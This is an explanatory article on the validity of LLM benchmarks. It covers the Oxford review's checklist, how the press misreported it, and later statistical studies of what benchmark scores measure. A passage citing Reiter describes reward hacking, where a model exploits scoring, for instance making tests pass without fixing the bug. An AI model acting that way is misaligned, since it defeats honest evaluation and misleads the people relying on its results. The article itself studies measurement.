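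In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less with perception than with text. A low overall score could therefore reflect a model's vision more than its logic. This kind of analysis needs people who know the subject and have time to read many responses, and new models may make different mistakes.

GSM8K's developers did no error analysis. Other researchers later sorted models' errors on the benchmark into types and used these to find better ways of prompting.

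### Justify construct validity

Finally, authors should set out the whole argument linking the definition, task, metric and claim, and explain why the benchmark matters in the real world. They should also compare it with similar benchmarks and discuss the compromises they made. For example, multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but models can exploit the format and people rarely use models that way. Free-text answers are more realistic but harder to score. Much of this requires only space in the paper and a willingness to point out the benchmark's weaknesses.

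The developers of GSM8K explain how its quality and size improve on earlier sets of maths problems. Bean and colleagues would have liked a discussion of how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general, but they judge GSM8K to be "a generally valid benchmark for measuring performance on grade school maths questions", though contamination has probably helped raise scores over time. As with the AIME, success on the questions is weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning in general than of skill at the kind of maths tested.

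### Using the checklist

Bean and colleagues recommend using the checklist early, when authors can still change the task, the questions and the metric, and again when they interpret the results. Authors would then publish it as an appendix, with their answers and a reason for every item they skipped. Researchers can also use it to assess an existing benchmark or adapt one to a new field, and the project's website has an interactive version. The review's main text lists 27 items, and its appendix adds a 28th under error analysis, which is to run experiments or propose new directions for improving models' scores.

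"Measuring what Matters" does not require every benchmark to satisfy every checklist item. A benchmark made from scratch has no reused data to document, and one with no human raters has no demographics to report. The checklist has no pass mark, and counting ticked boxes would mean little, because one badly chosen task can make a benchmark invalid even if it does everything else well.

A completed checklist records what authors decided and why, but it doesn't prove that the decisions were good. Someone has to judge whether a definition is "precise" or a rationale "clear", and two people could easily fill in the checklist differently for the same benchmark. The review's own reviewers agreed barely more often than chance on whether papers defined their phenomenon at all.

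The checklist also omits some useful evidence. None of its 28 items requires authors to test whether scores predict performance in real use or compare models with people, although the reviewers recorded human comparisons for every paper. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the related point that a benchmark can give the same score every time while covering too little of what it is meant to measure. Authors could complete every item, with good statistics and clean data, and still need evidence from outside the benchmark to show that its scores mean what they claim.

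## How journalists and researchers responded

The Oxford Internet Institute announced the review in a press release on 4 November 2025, and technology news sites soon covered it. They usually got the outline right, but several made the findings sound broader or more damning than they were. Researchers have since examined benchmarks by comparing the scores of dozens of models, which the review didn't do.

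### Press coverage

One inaccuracy started with the institute's press release, which stated that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". The review found that 21.8% of papers give no definition and another 37.4% give a contested one, so "around half" is far too high for missing definitions alone and a little too low for the combined 59.2%. Bean and colleagues were more careful on the project's summary page, where they wrote that roughly half lack "clear, uncontested definitions".

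The Register made stronger claims than the press release. It reported that about half of the benchmarks don't clearly define the concepts they test "or how to measure them", according to an extract in Briefly's *AI benchmarks hampered by bad science*. But every benchmark in the review has a task and a scoring rule, though whether these are good is an open question. The Register also reported that only 16% "use rigorous scientific methods" to compare models, but the review's finding was much narrower: 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Computing reported this figure correctly in *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*.

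Some journalists treated all the benchmarks in the review as safety tests. Quinn wrote of "over 440 AI safety benchmarks" in *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*. The headline of Tom's Guide's *AI safety tests are heavily flawed, new study finds* gives the same impression, though the article also mentions tests of problem-solving. Only 8.1% of the papers, about 36, present benchmarks for alignment, and more than twice as many present benchmarks for reasoning. Quinn and Computing both listed the UK's AI Security Institute first among the researchers' employers, which may have made the review look like a safety audit.

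Gizmodo ran the headline *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds* above the line "They're dumber than you think and they might be cheating." The review can't support that claim, because it didn't involve running any models. Flawed benchmarks can make models look better or worse than they are. Contamination raises scores, while strict answer formats and wrong answer keys lower them, and nobody can work out the net effect by reading papers.

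Gizmodo also used GSM8K to illustrate the claim that many benchmarks don't measure what they should, but Bean and colleagues chose it because its developers had followed many of the recommendations. Gizmodo reported "significant performance drops" on new questions without explaining that a separate team at Scale AI had found the drops in 2024, or that the scores of the leading models of the time hardly fell.

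Bean and Mahdi were more measured. Bean said in the press release that without shared definitions and sound measurement, it is hard to know whether models are really improving. Mahdi told NBC News, in a remark that Gizmodo reprinted, that seeing a first grader add two and five correctly is very likely not enough to conclude that the child has mastered mathematical reasoning. The comparison understates the difficulty of GSM8K a little, since its problems take several steps. But both men were discussing what people can conclude from a score, which is what the review examined.

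*Computing* added context that has little to do with the review, such as Google's withdrawal of its Gemma model from one platform after the model generated false allegations against a US senator. The review does not show that better benchmarks would have prevented this. *Computing* also pointed out that AI companies use internal tests that the reviewers never saw, which is an important limit of the review.

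### Objections to the review

Some readers online objected to the review's warning that the AIME's easy numbers make it a poor guide to how models handle larger ones. They argued that the exam was never meant to test arithmetic with large numbers, which computers have long done well, and that a model exploiting convenient numbers is doing what a clever student does.

If "mathematical reasoning" means planning a solution, easy numbers are an advantage because they keep arithmetic from interfering with the score. Bean and colleagues make much the same argument when they treat arithmetic as a confounder in GSM8K. Whether easy numbers are a fault therefore depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure arithmetic, which is a good reason to define the phenomenon being measured.

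The objection fails when someone uses an AIME score to support a claim about maths in general, as companies do. In Briefly's extract, The Register quotes the claim that GPT-5 "sets a new state of the art across math", and the evidence given is a score of 94.6% on AIME 2025.

Other readers argued that flawed benchmarks are still better than judging models by impressions. The review is compatible with this view, since it recommends better benchmarks rather than fewer. Some preferred to give two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. That avoids artificial tasks but has its own validity problem, because users may prefer a flattering or confident answer to a correct one.

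In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) cites the review among many complaints about faulty and contaminated benchmarks. But he argues that a deeper problem is that LLMs can solve benchmarks in ways that don't predict how useful they will be. One of these is reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the bug.

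The review's checklist wouldn't reliably detect reward hacking, since it doesn't include tests of real-world performance. It does include an analysis of errors, but a successful reward hack looks like a correct answer, so benchmark developers would find it only if they also read the responses that scored well.

### Measuring validity from model scores

Reviewers can tell from a benchmark paper whether it defines a phenomenon and justifies its choices, but not what the scores measure. Researchers can use scores from many models to check convergent and discriminant validity, which can help answer that question.

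Ryan Othniel Kearns took the statistical approach in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which appeared in February 2026. Kearns is the review's second author and wrote the paper as a master's thesis under Adam Mahdi, one of the review's senior authors, so it is not an independent check on the review. The thesis is also dated Trinity Term 2025, before the review came out.

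Kearns wanted to estimate the abilities behind a large set of scores on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. With LLMs, the main "ability" this method finds is largely a stand-in for size, because bigger LLMs do better on most tasks. Computer scientists instead use a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size, but it ignores measurement error and so fits the quirks of particular benchmarks.

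Kearns combined latent factor models with scaling laws. In his statistical model, a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its benchmark scores, with some error in each score. The combined model fitted the data better than latent factor models did after he adjusted for complexity, and it no longer produced a dominant size factor. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law method.

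Two benchmarks can agree merely because large models score well on both. Kearns also expects that averaging many imperfect measurements of an ability will produce a better one. That works if the benchmarks' flaws are unrelated, but not if they share a flaw, such as a scoring format that distorts results in the same way.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They cite the review as part of a growing body of work on validity, but none of them worked on the review. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They labelled each benchmark, for example as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). They then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and calculated how closely the model rankings on the other 48 matched.

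Model rankings were usually similar across benchmarks of the same capability. But rankings on a reasoning benchmark were about as similar to those on a knowledge benchmark as to those on another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks were much less consistent. Pairs of safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing, such as bias or refusal, often had correlations near or below zero.

The team then looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and compared predictions based on one ability shared by both benchmarks with predictions based on a separate ability for each. If separate abilities predict much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The table shows the average improvement in AUC, a measure of prediction on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

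| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two on over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Two on refusal | 0.021 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Modelling separate abilities helps less for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks, so there is little sign that the labels mark distinct abilities. It does help for refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests), where models that score well on one tend to score badly on the other. But a single tendency towards caution could produce the same result, because the shared-ability model can't represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other.

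Scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than concept labels did. The team used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks' rankings would correlate, with multiple choice, exact matching and LLM judges as the scoring formats. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When the team distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

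At least one well-known benchmark, BBQ, may be mislabeled. It tests for social stereotypes with questions such as this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings correlated more strongly with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

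Desai and colleagues accept that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean they were badly built, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. They also didn't control for general ability. Their open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a range that wide could by itself make most capability rankings agree. The findings still held when the team analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

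Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which appeared on 1 September 2026, is a method for estimating what each question measures. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, applied it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of them on reasoning and ten on safety. In a standard model of this type, with two abilities, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

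Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's strengths in the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the question depends on each, and d is its difficulty. Suppose a question in a safety benchmark has a₁ = 0.3 for safety, a₂ = 1.5 for reasoning and d = 0. An average model, with both strengths at 0, has a 50% chance of getting it right. One extra unit of safety raises that to 57%, but one extra unit of reasoning raises it to 82%, so the question mostly measures reasoning.

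Ai2's analysis didn't use information about each benchmark's purpose, but it still produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ again aligned much more with reasoning, so two teams reached the same conclusion by different methods. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, also aligned more with reasoning, but in reverse, because it rewards models for not providing the knowledge. A weak model can therefore get a good safety score because it doesn't know the answers.

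Most questions in HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, aligned with safety, but requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics aligned much less. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared HarmBench's score patterns with random data and also concluded that the benchmark doesn't cleanly measure one trait. Ai2 cautions that such mixtures don't necessarily make a benchmark flawed. The two dimensions also depend on which benchmarks are included, and a pool that covered more than reasoning and safety might well produce other dimensions.

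These studies support the review's warnings about confounders and unclear concepts. They don't test its percentages, which describe papers, and they don't show that benchmarks with better papers produce more valid scores. Researchers could start to check whether they do, because the review's coded answers and Desai and colleagues' model scores are both public. Developers of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same 53 models and see which existing benchmarks give similar results. This would take far less computing time than the original study, which used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 processors.

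### Moritz Hardt on rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models. In his book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual criticisms and asks why benchmarks nevertheless drove so much progress. His answer is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although scores don't. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, also tended to do well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

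On this view, a benchmark can help researchers choose the better of two models even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* compares such a benchmark to a compass, which only has to point the right way. Someone who uses a score to certify that a model is safe or competent needs the score itself to show how safe or competent the model is. The review's criticisms matter most for certification.

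Hardt thinks LLM benchmarks work less well than ImageNet did. Developers train LLMs on huge amounts of web text, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing, which outsiders can't easily do with closed models. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. LLM judges are also biased towards themselves. When the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-labelled answers would.

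Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. Desai and colleagues compared model rankings, which Hardt values, and their results suggest that some kinds of benchmarks are more broken than others. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the 53 models in a similar order, though this is little help in comparing the best models when they are close. For bias and refusal, the order often changed with the benchmark, so a developer who wants to know which of two models is less biased could get opposite answers from two tests.
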